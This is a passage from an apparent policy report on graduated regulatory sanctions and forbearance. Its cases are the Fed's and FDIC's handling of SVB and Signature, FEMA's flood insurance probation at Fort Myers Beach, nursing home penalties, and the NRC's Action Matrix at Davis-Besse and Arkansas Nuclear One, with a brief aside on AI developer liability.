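GAO reviewed 16 of the Fed's findings and concluded that the Fed had clearly told SVB what to correct in all of them, so poor communication does not explain the delay. In the earlier formula, the chance of detection (p) was high, but the chance that detection led to a penalty (q) was close to zero. SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, concluded that its supervision "did not work with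 sufficient force and urgency".

The Fed's procedures listed ten factors for examiners to consider before recommending enforcement, including the number of open findings, but set no threshold for that number. In November 2024, GAO also identified a legal weakness. The Fed had published its governance and risk management standards only as guidance, and in 2021 it had adopted a policy of not bringing enforcement actions for failure to follow guidance. The OCC has had enforceable standards for large banks since 2014. The Fed's legal weakness probably mattered less than the habit of waiting, because the Fed could still have acted against SVB for unsafe practices under a separate law.

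### What the 2023 failures cost

The government guaranteed all deposits at the two banks, including those above the insurance limit, because officials feared that a run would spread. In March 2024, the FDIC estimated the total loss at $22.5 billion and attributed $19.2 billion of it to that guarantee. It has since lowered the guarantee's estimated cost to $16.7 billion, as of September 30, 2025. Adding the rest of the loss, about $3.2 billion in GAO's November 2024 report, brings the total to roughly $20 billion.

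By law, other banks must repay the cost of the guarantee. They had paid $14.7 billion by the end of 2025 and still owed $2.0 billion (Gentry, 2025, *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board*). The Congressional Research Service notes that the guarantee may have prevented further failures but also gives large depositors less reason to watch how much risk their bank takes. SVB's shareholders received no such protection. In August 2026, a federal judge found that SVB's management had negligently put yield ahead of safety, and ruled that the FDIC could keep $1.71 billion in deposits that the former parent's creditors wanted back (Williams, 2026, *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*).

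### Triggers other than capital

In 2011, GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers tied to unsafe practices. The regulators decided not to propose them to Congress, and Fed officials later told GAO that they had not carefully considered the triggers' advantages and disadvantages.

In March 2024, GAO asked Congress to consider requiring such triggers, suggesting measures of interest rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management. It also told the Fed to adopt measurable criteria for moving from a warning to an enforcement action. In November 2024, it recommended that the Fed decide whether to make its governance standards enforceable and finish a rule that Congress ordered in section 166 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. That section requires early intervention at large financial companies, using forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Fed missed the January 2012 deadline and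 never finalized the rule it proposed that year.

The possible triggers have different weaknesses.

| Trigger | Example | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | Liquid assets fall below the withdrawals expected over 30 days | Banks may hoard cash when they should use it |
| Growth or concentration | Assets triple in two years | The next crisis may have different causes |
| Examiners' findings | A bank leaves a serious weakness uncorrected for a year | Officials can soften the finding to avoid the sanction |
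| Market prices | Investors demand much higher interest on the bank's debt | Traders may try to set off the trigger for profit |

The Fed raised the hoarding objection against the section 166 rule. Suppose a bank has $100 million of liquid assets and its regulator's formula predicts $95 million of withdrawals over 30 days, so its liquidity ratio is 105 percent. Depositors then withdraw $10 million, leaving the bank with $90 million. The formula had assumed that only 40 percent of those deposits would leave, so predicted withdrawals fall by just $4 million, to $91 million, and the ratio drops to 99 percent. If that triggers a penalty, the bank has broken the rule by using its liquid assets for their intended purpose, and other banks may respond by refusing to lend in a crisis.

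This is a good argument against a severe penalty at exactly 100 percent, but a weaker one against a requirement to report the shortfall and submit a plan to correct it. The Fed says its existing liquidity rules already impose that requirement. It also argued that its other rules cover much of section 166, though its officials acknowledged that market triggers and some limits on payments to shareholders are still missing.

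Examiners' findings are harder for a bank to manipulate than a ratio, but they give officials another opportunity for forbearance. GAO interviewed examiners of four FDIC-supervised banks. At two of the banks, examiners said FDIC managers had substantially changed or deleted findings without consulting the team. Managers would have more reason to do this if a finding automatically led to a sanction. GAO recommended requiring meetings where examiners and managers discuss changes and record any disagreement.

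### False alarms and missed failures

Any trigger will flag some sound banks and miss some failing ones. Suppose there are 4,000 banks, of which 40 will fail within two years unless supervisors intervene. A sensitive trigger flags 80 percent of the failing banks and 5 percent of the sound ones. A stricter one flags 60 percent and 1 percent, respectively.

| | Sensitive trigger | Stricter trigger |
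|---|---|---|
| Failing banks flagged | 32 | 24 |
| Failing banks missed | 8 | 16 |
| Sound banks flagged | 198 | 40 |
| Share of flagged banks that would have failed | 14% | 38% |

The sensitive trigger catches eight more failing banks but flags 158 more sound ones. If early action saves every failing bank it reaches, the extra false alarms are worthwhile when a failure costs at least 20 times as much as a false alarm. The harm from a false alarm depends on the sanction. Asking a sound bank for a remediation plan takes some staff time, while closing it by mistake would destroy a good business. Supervisors can therefore use an unreliable trigger for mild sanctions and require stronger evidence for severe ones.

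Some evidence suggests that a long deadline for correcting problems would flag few banks. About 9 percent of the concerns the OCC raised in 2018 were still open in May 2023, but they involved only 26 institutions, out of roughly 940 that it supervised in 2024. About half of these open concerns were already linked to enforcement actions. A two-year deadline would flag many more banks, since 28 percent of the OCC's concerns stayed open longer than that.

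At Signature, a one-year deadline could have led the FDIC to consider enforcement in 2019. At SVB, a limit on growth would have given an early warning, but a liquidity trigger might not have. Examiners found in 2020 that the bank's own model showed ample cash, although the model did not cover a crisis of 30 days or less. GAO is confident that non-capital triggers would reduce losses to the fund, but it relies heavily on evidence from banks that failed and has not estimated how many sound banks would set off the triggers.

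FDIC officials told GAO that such triggers would help banks avoid the mistakes of 2023 and would cost little to introduce. But they doubted that the warning signs of past crises would apply to future ones, and worried that the public would see some triggers as restrictions on lending. Fed officials wanted examiners to keep the freedom to judge each bank separately. GAO cited a report by the Bank for International Settlements that favored fixed rules as a minimum, combined with discretion for risks that the rules miss. SVB's examiners already had discretion, so fixed rules would have addressed what went wrong there.

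### Changes in 2025 and 2026

According to GAO, Congress had not acted on the agency's request for new triggers by February 2026. In July, Congress passed a housing law that applies when a bank fails and the government guarantees its uninsured deposits. The law requires the bank's regulator to report on how it supervised the bank, and expands GAO's review of such cases. Like the existing reviews after large losses, these requirements may make officials more cautious about forbearance, but they do not require officials to act before a bank fails.

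The Fed agreed in 2024 to clarify when examiners should escalate a problem, but its staff were still evaluating the procedures in August 2026. It has also commissioned a new review of the 2023 failures. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that Fed staff conducted the earlier review quickly and with a limited scope. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), a senator objected that at least three government reviews already existed. In October, the Fed announced that it would reorganize supervision into five regions and raise the size at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Barr's review had found that the Fed's lighter standards for smaller banks did not account for how far SVB's failure could spread.

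The FDIC moved toward stricter escalation, then retreated. In August 2023, it told examiners to consider enforcement whenever a bank left a serious problem uncorrected for a full examination cycle, and it planned to make escalation the default. It proposed enforceable governance standards that October but had withdrawn them by May 2025. GAO reports that by August 2025 the FDIC had built a system for tracking its supervisory recommendations. A year later, the FDIC abolished both supervisory recommendations and matters requiring board attention as categories of finding. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the agency will convert open findings into matters requiring attention where appropriate and close the others. The FDIC's supervision division also spent $47 million less on salaries than budgeted in 2025, when the agency had a hiring freeze.

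The FDIC made the change alongside the rule that narrowed the definition of an unsafe practice from November 2. That rule also limits warnings, known as matters requiring attention. As originally proposed, it allowed them only if a bank had broken a banking law or if an imprudent practice had caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm or a material risk to the insurance fund, according to the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). Examiners can still suggest other improvements, but these are not binding. The Fed did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

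The OCC and the FDIC cite SVB as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks. Only 15 of the 68 findings that the Fed sent to SVB concerned liquidity or risk management, which gives their argument some support. With fewer minor complaints, the important ones might have stood out. But the Fed did not enforce those 15, and the new rule sets no deadline by which an uncorrected finding must lead to a penalty. The rule also makes early warnings harder to justify. Under it, an examiner in 2021 would have had to show that SVB's flawed stress tests could reasonably be expected to cause the bank material financial harm, two years before they did.

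## Flood insurance and nursing homes: lesser penalties before exclusion from a federal program

The National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) is public insurance with conditions, and its rules impose a surcharge before exclusion. Congress created it in 1968 because private insurers found flood coverage unprofitable. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs it, and residents can buy the insurance only if their town or county agrees to regulate building on land that floods. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counted 22,745 participating communities in March 2026 and put the program's annual revenue from policyholders at about $4.6 billion.

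The main conditions apply where the chance of a flood in any year is at least 1 percent. The community must require a permit for all development there, and the lowest floor of a new home must be at or above the level such a flood would reach. An older building must meet the same standard if repairing it would cost at least half its market value. After a hurricane, local officials may therefore have to tell neighbors who have just lost their homes that they cannot rebuild them as they were.

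### From a warning letter to suspension

eCFR's *Suspension of community eligibility*, the text of 44 CFR 59.24, sets out what FEMA must do when a community fails to enforce its building rules.

| Stage | What FEMA does | Effect on insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Gives the community at least 90 days' written warning with a list of its failures, writes to every policyholder, and issues a press release at least 60 days before probation | None |
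| Probation | Declares the community's program noncompliant and adds $50 to each policy sold or renewed | Cover stays on sale |
| Suspension | Gives the community 30 days to argue its case and 30 days' notice of the suspension | Nobody can buy or renew a policy |
| Reinstatement | Requires a formal local promise to enforce the rules and evidence of corrections, and may wait up to a year or put the community back on probation | Cover returns |

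The community can stop the process during the notice period by correcting its procedures and remedying violations "to the maximum extent possible". Under that standard, it does not have to fix buildings that local officials have no legal or practical way to fix.

The surcharge rose from $25 to $50 in October 1992 and has not changed since. It does not depend on the price of the policy or the seriousness of the breach. FEMA's *Surcharge (Insurance)* explains that it runs for a full year even if the community complies sooner, and that another full year begins if probation lasts a day beyond that. Residents therefore pay the same whether their town corrects everything in the second month or the eleventh.

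For many policyholders, the discount lost during probation costs more than the $50 surcharge. Communities that do more than the minimum can join the Community Rating System, which lowers premiums in steps of 5 percent, up to 45 percent. A community on probation drops to the bottom class, which gets no discount. Suppose a homeowner's policy costs $2,000 before a 25 percent discount. Probation raises the bill from $1,500 to $2,050, and $500 of the increase comes from the lost discount. Losing a 25 percent discount costs more than the surcharge on any policy with a full price above $200.

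Most communities have no discount to lose. According to GAO's *National Flood Insurance Program* (2020), only about 5 percent belonged to the rating system in 2017, though those communities accounted for more than 69 percent of policies. For the rest, the $50 charge was the only financial penalty short of suspension.

When a community is suspended, ordinary annual policies remain in force until they expire but cannot be renewed, so coverage across the community disappears over the following year. FEMA likewise ended three-year policies at the close of the current policy year and refunded the premiums for the remaining years. Depositors have a comparable grace period when their bank loses its insurance, but unlike homeowners, who cannot move their houses to another town, they can move their money to another bank.

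Suspension affects more than flood insurance. According to FEMA's *National Flood Insurance Community Status and Public Notification*, a suspended community's flood zones also lose federal grants and loans for development, federal mortgage guarantees, and federal disaster aid to repair insurable buildings after a flood. If the community later rejoins, owners whose policies lapsed may lose certain discounts and pay a premium that reflects the full risk.

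FEMA skips probation for some breaches. If a community fails to adopt adequate flood regulations by the deadline, or repeals the ones it has, FEMA suspends it after notice. Officials can verify such a breach by checking whether the community has the required ordinance. Determining whether a community enforces the ordinance takes inspections and judgment, and FEMA has been slow to act on enforcement failures.

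### A sanction that FEMA seldom uses

*An Evaluation of Compliance with the National Flood Insurance Program Part A* (Monday, Grill and colleagues, 2006), a study done under a contract with FEMA, reports that FEMA had by then sent 104 letters threatening probation, put communities on probation 49 times, and suspended 10 communities for failing to enforce their ordinances. Communities complied in 85 percent of the cases in which FEMA formally threatened or imposed probation.

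This is a good success rate, though FEMA chose which communities to threaten and may have picked ones it expected to respond. The small number of cases is harder to defend. Monday and colleagues estimated that 70 to 85 percent of communities nationwide were compliant, including those that corrected their problems within two years. The program had about 20,000 communities, so 3,000 to 6,000 were noncompliant. The estimate rests on incomplete records, but even if it is far off, noncompliant communities would still greatly outnumber the 49 probations in the program's history.

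FEMA staff gave several reasons for holding back on sanctions. The same people who helped a community improve its program also had to recommend punishing it. They were unsure how much documentation a sanction required, and they worried about political pressure, since a political appointee headed each regional office. Many federal and state officials thought FEMA was very unlikely to apply sanctions in most cases. Some senior regional officials closed the files on community visits while violations remained, occasionally over the objections of the staff who had made the visit. This made a penalty unlikely without anyone having to announce a decision not to impose one.

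FEMA aimed to visit every high-risk community at least once in five years, but GAO found that from January 2008 to July 2019 it met that goal for 13 percent of them in Florida and 5 percent in Texas. It did not visit 31 percent of the high-risk communities in Texas at all. About 29 percent of visit records in Florida and 23 percent in Texas stayed open for three years or more, and FEMA officials could not say whether those communities still had violations or someone had forgotten to close the records. The officials told GAO that they regarded probation and suspension as a last resort. FEMA's guidance set no limit on how long a deficiency could remain before enforcement began.

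In June 2025, FEMA's public list showed six communities on probation and one, Logan County, Colorado, suspended since March 2023 for failure to enforce. Five of the six were already on probation in the September 2024 version of the list, FEMA's *Notices of Suspended Eligibility*. One of the five, Moffett, Oklahoma, had only nine flood policies when it faced probation in 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Oklahoma Town Facing Probation From National Flood Insurance Program* (2022). The surcharge would total $450 a year for the whole town. A town council seems unlikely to change its building policy to save residents that much, and Moffett was still on the list nearly three years later.

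### Fort Myers Beach, 2024 to 2026

The sixth community was Fort Myers Beach, a Florida resort town that Hurricane Ian devastated in September 2022. Many owners rebuilt quickly, some without permits, and temporary trailers and other structures went up in the flood zone.

FEMA first tried to remove the flood insurance discounts of several communities in Lee County, including Fort Myers Beach, in the spring of 2024. Local officials disputed the findings. Two members of the House and both Florida senators urged FEMA to reverse its decision, and it paused the penalty within days (Cape Coral Breeze, *Officials welcome FEMA’s decision to ‘pause’ action impacting flood insurance discounts*, 2024). Losing the discounts is a lesser penalty than suspension, but it was large enough that politicians fought it.

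On July 19, FEMA began the probation process instead. It gave five communities 121 days to correct their remaining deficiencies and let residents keep their discounts in the meantime (WGCU, 2024). In August, FEMA sent insurers *Potential probation from the National Flood Insurance Program* (2024), which contained the warning letter for policyholders. FEMA used the letter to explain the surcharge, the lost discount and the possibility of suspension, and to ask residents to support their community's efforts to comply.

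Four of the five communities avoided probation. The fifth, Fort Myers Beach, completed only two of its five tasks by the November 18 deadline. It had written a plan and set up a process for assessing damage after future storms, but it had not finished checking the permits for rebuilt properties, shown that it was pursuing violations, or removed structures that it should never have allowed. FEMA's letter *National Flood Insurance Program Participation* (2024) put the town on probation, added the $50 surcharge at once, and ended the town's 25 percent discount from April 1, 2025. It also barred the town from applying for a new discount for at least two years after probation began.

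By late April 2025, FEMA had accepted that the town had met all five conditions and promised to lift probation on November 18, the first date the surcharge could end. A site visit in July then found 252 properties out of compliance, and FEMA demanded more corrections. In November, *Fort Myers Beach to be taken off FEMA probation* (Mayberg, 2025) reported that FEMA had closed the case with 81 percent of those properties compliant, which left about 48 that were not.

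A month later, the town regained its old rating. WGCU's *Return of Class 5 flood insurance rating was a surprise* (2025) quotes the town manager, Will McKannay, who had expected a lower rating at best. The 25 percent discount returned on April 1, 2026, so residents lost it for one year. Under FEMA's original letter, the town could not have applied for it before November 2026.

In a 2026 article for ICMA, an association of local government managers, McKannay and his deputy describe how the town recovered. Staff from several departments met twice a week to go through the problem properties one by one. They first explained the rules to owners, many of whom only had to complete missing paperwork, and then took holdouts before a special magistrate. The two managers say the turning point came when FEMA told them it would judge the town by whether it had done everything within its authority, even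 if some owners still refused to comply.

They have an interest in telling a success story, but the sequence of events supports much of their account. Four communities made corrections under threat of probation, and the fifth made most of its corrections while on probation. FEMA never had to suspend any of them. The case also gives other towns reason to doubt FEMA's threats, because the agency backed down in April 2024 and then restored the discount earlier than it had said it would.

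### Residents pay for the town's breach

The town, which issues the permits, commits the breach by failing to enforce the rules, but policyholders pay the flood insurance surcharge. A homeowner who raised her house to the required height pays the same $50 as one who rebuilt illegally. An owner who rebuilt illegally and has no flood insurance pays nothing. FEMA tells policyholders in its notice that they will pay more "because of actions by their community".

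The surcharge can still influence the town if residents complain to the officials who can fix the problem. Monday and colleagues describe how this worked in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, which had improperly exempted 44 buildings from the rules. When the parish missed a deadline to correct them, FEMA removed its discount. The parish publicized the loss, warned residents that probation would bring a surcharge, and threatened to sue the owners of the illegal buildings. Many owners then paid for the corrections themselves, and by June 2004 only six cases remained.

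This kind of pressure depends on how many residents have insurance. When Monday and colleagues wrote, about half of the communities in the program had fewer than 10 policies. In August 2004, 3,452 communities had none, so a surcharge of any size would have cost their residents nothing. Residents who do face higher premiums may find it easier to complain to their senator than to persuade a neighbor to elevate his house.

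Section 1316 of the National Flood Insurance Act provides a more precise penalty. A community can declare an individual building in violation, and the program then denies it insurance. This penalizes the building's owner without affecting the neighbors' cover. Lafourche Parish considered using section 1316 for its last six cases but was unsure whether FEMA would expect it to prosecute the owners first.

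A surcharge on an AI developer would avoid much of this problem because the firm that broke the conditions would receive the bill.

### Nursing homes before and after 1987

Congress added lesser penalties for nursing homes after officials had for years rarely used the largest one, exclusion from Medicare and Medicaid. Most residents rely on Medicare, the federal health program mainly for people over 65, or Medicaid, the federal and state program for people with low incomes. A home must meet federal standards to receive money from either program, and state inspectors visit about once a year and after complaints. A home that loses both sources of income often has to close, and its frail residents have to move.

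Before 1987, termination from the programs was the main penalty. A 1980 law also let the government deny payment for new admissions, but only in limited circumstances. Homes could usually escape termination by correcting their problems before it took effect, and nothing stopped them from breaking the rules again afterward. GAO reported in 1987 that more than a third of the homes it reviewed had failed to meet minimum federal standards in three consecutive inspections.

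Congress passed a nursing home reform law in December 1987, but the enforcement rules did not take effect until July 1995. The law and the rules gave officials a range of penalties.

| Penalty | How it works |
|---|---|
| Directed plan of correction | Officials tell the home what to fix and by when |
| Fine | The home pays up to $10,000 a day under the original law |
| Denial of payment for new admissions | Medicare and Medicaid keep paying for current residents but not for new ones |
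| Temporary management | An outside manager runs the home while it corrects its problems |
| Termination | Medicare and Medicaid stop paying the home |

Denial of payment for new admissions is well suited to cases where exclusion would hurt the people the program serves. Current residents can stay, and the home keeps the income it needs to care for them. But as residents leave, the home cannot replace them with others whose care the programs will pay for, so its revenue falls and its owners lose more the longer they wait to comply.

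The rules also set deadlines, much as prompt corrective action does for banks. If a home still does not comply three months after the inspection, the government must stop paying for new admissions. After six months, it must expel the home from the program. If a breach has caused or is likely to cause serious injury or death, which the rules call immediate jeopardy, the home has 23 days to remove the danger. Otherwise, officials must expel it or bring in a temporary manager.

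### Homes that complied only until the next inspection

A home can avoid all these deadlines by complying briefly. Suppose inspectors find in January that staff are leaving patients with untreated bedsores. The home hires more nurses, passes a second inspection in March and lets the nurses go in the summer. When inspectors find bedsores again the following January, the home gets another three months to comply. Harrington's model of pollution enforcement predicts this kind of alternation between compliance and violation, and GAO found a similar pattern in nursing homes.

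In 1999, GAO studied 74 homes with a history of serious problems in California, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas. In most cases, the penalties federal officials began to impose never took effect, typically because the home corrected its problems during the grace period. The government then required immediate penalties for homes where successive inspections found harm to residents.

GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2007) re-examined 63 of those homes, using their records for fiscal years 2000 through 2005. Almost half kept moving in and out of compliance, and 19 did so at least four times. They corrected their problems temporarily, then harmed residents again, even after penalties had taken effect. GAO chose the homes because of their bad records, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happened nationwide, but these were the homes that the new penalties most needed to change.

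The study found weaknesses in nearly every penalty that officials used:

- The median fine was $350 to $500 a day, although the maximum for harm short of immediate jeopardy was $3,000. Homes did not have to pay until they had exhausted their appeals, which could take years.
- More than half of the denials of payment gave the home three months to comply first, when officials could have allowed 15 days or less.
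- In about 22 percent of the cases that called for an immediate penalty, GAO found no record of one.
- Officials terminated only two of the 63 homes for poor care.

A fine of $500 a day can be cheaper than compliance. A home that saves $600 a day by leaving nursing shifts unfilled still gains $100 a day even if it is fined for every day it is short of staff. A fine of $3,000 a day would deter the home if it expected to pay for more than a fifth of those days. Congress had authorized fines large enough to deter, but officials mostly chose amounts near the bottom of the range.

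Officials hesitated to exclude homes from the program because residents might have nowhere else nearby to go, and because moving can harm old and ill residents. These serious concerns do not explain the low fines, since a higher fine would not have required anyone to move, except perhaps where a home was close to bankruptcy. Officials also preferred penalties that gave homes time to correct their problems, which made the penalties less likely to take effect.

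The number of penalties against the 63 homes fell during the period, in line with the national trend. GAO could not tell whether the cause was better care, a change in enforcement policy or inspectors missing more problems. The homes were still harming residents more often than others in their states.

### Attempts to deal with repeat violators

In 2010, Congress addressed one of GAO's criticisms, that owners could delay paying fines for years by appealing. The Affordable Care Act allowed the government to collect fines and hold them in escrow during an appeal. The law also let officials halve the fine for a home that reported its own violation and corrected it promptly, but limited this reduction for repeated violations.

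The worst homes also face closer supervision through the Special Focus Facility program, which inspects them about twice as often as other homes. In 2009, GAO estimated that about 580 homes, or 4 percent of the total, could count as the worst performers, but the program had room for 136. In October 2022, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which enforces the federal standards, made it harder to leave the program and said it would monitor homes for three years after they left. It also said it would consider terminating any home that put residents in immediate jeopardy in two inspections while in the program. Termination therefore remains discretionary, as it was for GAO's 63 homes, two of which were terminated.

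Repeated violations remained common for less serious problems. In 2020, GAO reported that 82 percent of the homes inspected between 2013 and 2017 had broken infection control rules at least once, and about half of those did so in consecutive years. Inspectors rated nearly all the violations as not severe, and penalties took effect for only about 1 percent. The findings became more troubling when COVID-19 reached nursing homes that year, but they do not show that stronger enforcement would have prevented any particular outbreak.

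In 2024, CMS also adopted a rule that allowed it to fine a home both for each day of noncompliance and for each violation after the same inspection. Previously, it had to choose one or the other. The change makes higher fines possible, but the main problem in 2007 was that officials were not using the range of fines already available to them.

### Surcharges, records and deadlines

Fort Myers Beach shows that a community may respond to a limited penalty. It does not show that the $50 surcharge was enough by itself, because FEMA combined it with a lost discount, bad publicity and possible suspension. Moffett, where few people had policies, spent years on the probation list without a similar recovery. A flat surcharge is easy to administer and leaves cover in place, but the person who pays it must be able to correct the breach.

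Nursing homes pose a different problem because a larger daily fine would not by itself stop a home from restarting the three-month clock. Suppose a home breaks the rules for 80 days each year. After four years it has spent 320 days in breach without reaching the three-month deadline. If the law added up the days of breach over any two-year period, the home would reach 90 days on the tenth day of its second violation. Officials would then have to deny payment for new admissions even if the home again promised to hire more nurses.

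## Nuclear reactors: closer inspection and shutdown under a federal indemnity

An American nuclear plant that breaks safety rules keeps its accident coverage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs who pays victims after an accident, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles breaches separately, through extra inspections, fines and shutdown orders.

### Who pays after a reactor accident

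The amounts below come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The plant's insurer | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums, due only after an accident | The operators of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same operators, up to 5 percent more | About $750 million |
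| Anything above that | Nobody in advance; Congress decides | Not fixed |

If an accident did $3 billion of damage, the insurer would pay $500 million and the operators would owe about $26 million for each of the 95 reactors. The operator that caused the accident would pay no more per reactor than the others.

Several AI proposals borrow from this system. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, the NRC indemnifies only licensees that must carry less than $560 million of cover. A large power reactor carries far more, so its federal indemnity is zero. The law caps the operators' liability at the amounts in the first three rows of the table, and commits Congress to "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" if the damage exceeds the cap. Victims of a very large accident would probably get federal money, but they would have no contractual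 right to it. Trout and colleagues therefore overstate the federal commitment when they describe the government as covering whatever the industry does not.

Where the federal indemnity applies, a licensee's breach does not reduce what victims receive. Under eCFR's *Form of indemnity agreement with licensees furnishing insurance policies*, the government's obligations "shall not be affected by any failure on the part of the licensee". The one exception is damage to the licensee's own property, so a breach can still cost the firm money. The operator's bankruptcy does not release the government either.

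The agreement also bars operators from arguing in their defense that they were not at fault for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so victims need not prove negligence. The NRC decides which accidents qualify. It ruled that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not, although insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

An operator that refuses to pay its retrospective premium faces graduated sanctions, which do not delay compensation to victims. The NRC can pay on the operator's behalf, which gives the government a claim on all the operator's property. If the operator can afford to repay the money but has not done so 120 days after the NRC tells it to, the NRC moves to suspend its license for 30 days. After that, the NRC can terminate the license.

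### What insurers charge for safety

American Nuclear Insurers, a single pool, writes all the private liability insurance for reactors. In 2025 its average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million a year, or 0.22 percent of the $500 million coverage limit. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) reports that the pool's engineers inspect plants regularly and share their recommendations with operators, and that nuclear insurers set prices using models of how accidents could happen.

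The amount a bad safety record adds to the premium is not well documented publicly, but it cannot matter much to an operator. Doubling the average premium would add $1.1 million a year, while correcting serious safety problems can cost tens of millions.

Pressure from other operators may be stronger, since all of them pay if one plant has an accident. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures the plants themselves, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that conducts its own inspections. Trout describes how a utility once ignored the institute's warnings, and the institute got its chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by passing those warnings to the board and the NRC. This sanctioned the managers without affecting the utility's cover. But it is only one case, and Trout's argument that insurers improve safety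 rests on theory and examples rather than a comparison of accident rates.

### The Action Matrix, column by column

Since 2000 the NRC has sorted reactors into five columns of a table called the Action Matrix, based on performance indicators and inspection findings. Operators report the indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, every quarter. NRC inspectors write up a finding when an operator falls short of a standard. Each indicator and finding gets a color, from Green for very low safety significance up through White, Yellow and Red.

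For many findings, the color depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase below 1 in a million is Green, 1 to 10 in a million is White, 10 to 100 in a million is Yellow, and anything higher is Red. Suppose a broken backup generator raises the risk by 100 in a million per year while it is out of action. If it was broken for 73 days, a fifth of a year, the increase is 20 in a million and the finding is Yellow.

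The table follows the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual as revised in May.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Additional inspection | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only Green inputs, or White findings that the operator identified itself | None | Correct problems through its own program |
| 2. Regulatory response | Any number of other White inputs | A review of the operator's analysis and corrections | Find the causes and discuss them with an NRC manager |
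| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow input | A broader review, with an independent check of how far the problem extends | Also examine whether its safety culture contributed |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more Yellow inputs, or one Red | A wide inspection of the plant, including its safety culture | Carry out an improvement plan, hire outsiders to assess its safety culture and meet the commissioners |
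| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will run the plant safely | Special oversight of a closed plant | Stay shut until the NRC is satisfied |

The first four columns work much like prompt corrective action. Once a color is final, it determines the column and the extra inspection. A senior official must approve any departure from the table and tell the commissioners. A finding counts while the operator appeals, unlike a nursing home's fine before 2010.

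Column 5 has no numerical trigger. The manual gives examples, such as multiple serious violations or a pattern of failing to fix known problems, but officials have to decide whether a plant's performance has become unacceptable. They also have wide discretion in Column 4, where they can issue orders but the only mandatory regulatory action is a letter recording what the operator has promised to do.

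The rules for leaving a column address a problem that nursing home inspectors could not solve. If a plant's indicator turns White in spring and returns to Green in summer, the plant stays in Column 2 until it passes the extra inspection. A plant in Column 4 must also complete everything in the letter, and the NRC can continue closer oversight for two more years. However, a finding that would have counted for at least four quarters before 2023 now stops counting as soon as the operator passes the inspection. An operator that repairs one fault and then lets another develop therefore starts again with a clean record.

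The matrix contains no fines, which the NRC imposes under a separate policy, mainly for violations that were willful, obstructed the regulator or had actual safety consequences. The NRC also bills operators for inspectors' time, which works as a small automatic surcharge. Even 3,000 hours at $300 an hour would come to only $900,000.

### Davis-Besse, 2001 to 2006

Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio owned by FirstEnergy, was in Column 1 when it came close to a serious accident. In August 2001 the NRC asked operators of similar reactors about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, and wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its refueling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but did not issue it, and instead agreed to let the reactor run until mid-February.

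In March 2002, workers found that acid leaking from a cracked nozzle had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the reactor's high-pressure water.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced the decision to wait. GAO reported in 2004 that the NRC had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer. GAO also found that the agency had no specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. The NRC showed forbearance even though its officials had already written the shutdown order and the delay was only six weeks.

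Once the damage was visible, the NRC was much firmer. It barred FirstEnergy from restarting the reactor without permission and placed the plant under its special process for reactors that are shut down with serious problems. FirstEnergy had to replace the lid, repair other safety equipment, and show that it had improved its system for correcting faults and its staff's willingness to report them. The NRC allowed a restart in March 2004, on condition that outsiders assess the plant every year for five years. Davis-Besse spent 12 quarters under the special process, including about a year after the reactor restarted, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Safety Imperfection*.

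The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005, the largest fine it had imposed up to then. In 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, and acknowledged that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the plant's condition. Together these penalties were small compared with the more than $600 million FirstEnergy spent on repairs and replacement electricity, so the main deterrent for a plant owner is the shutdown.

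### Arkansas Nuclear One, 2013 to 2018

Arkansas Nuclear One kept operating during its three years in Column 4. In March 2013, a temporary crane at the two-reactor plant collapsed and dropped a generator part weighing more than 500 tons, killing one worker and injuring eight. The falling part also damaged equipment and cut off one reactor's outside power supply.

The NRC took more than a year to finalize its color ratings. Its preliminary finding was Red for Unit 1 and Yellow for Unit 2. After hearing from Entergy, the plant's owner, it made both Yellow in June 2014. Early in 2015 it added another Yellow finding for poor flood protection, which moved the plant to Column 4 in March, two years after the accident. If the Red finding had stood, Unit 1 would have entered Column 4 nine months sooner.

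Entergy reported spending more than $50 million in 2015 alone to prepare for the inspection and improve the plant. The NRC returned both reactors to Column 1 in June 2018. Entergy corrected the problems without a shutdown order, and its customers continued to receive electricity. Other plants have taken longer, including one reactor at Point Beach in Wisconsin that spent 16 quarters in Column 4, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

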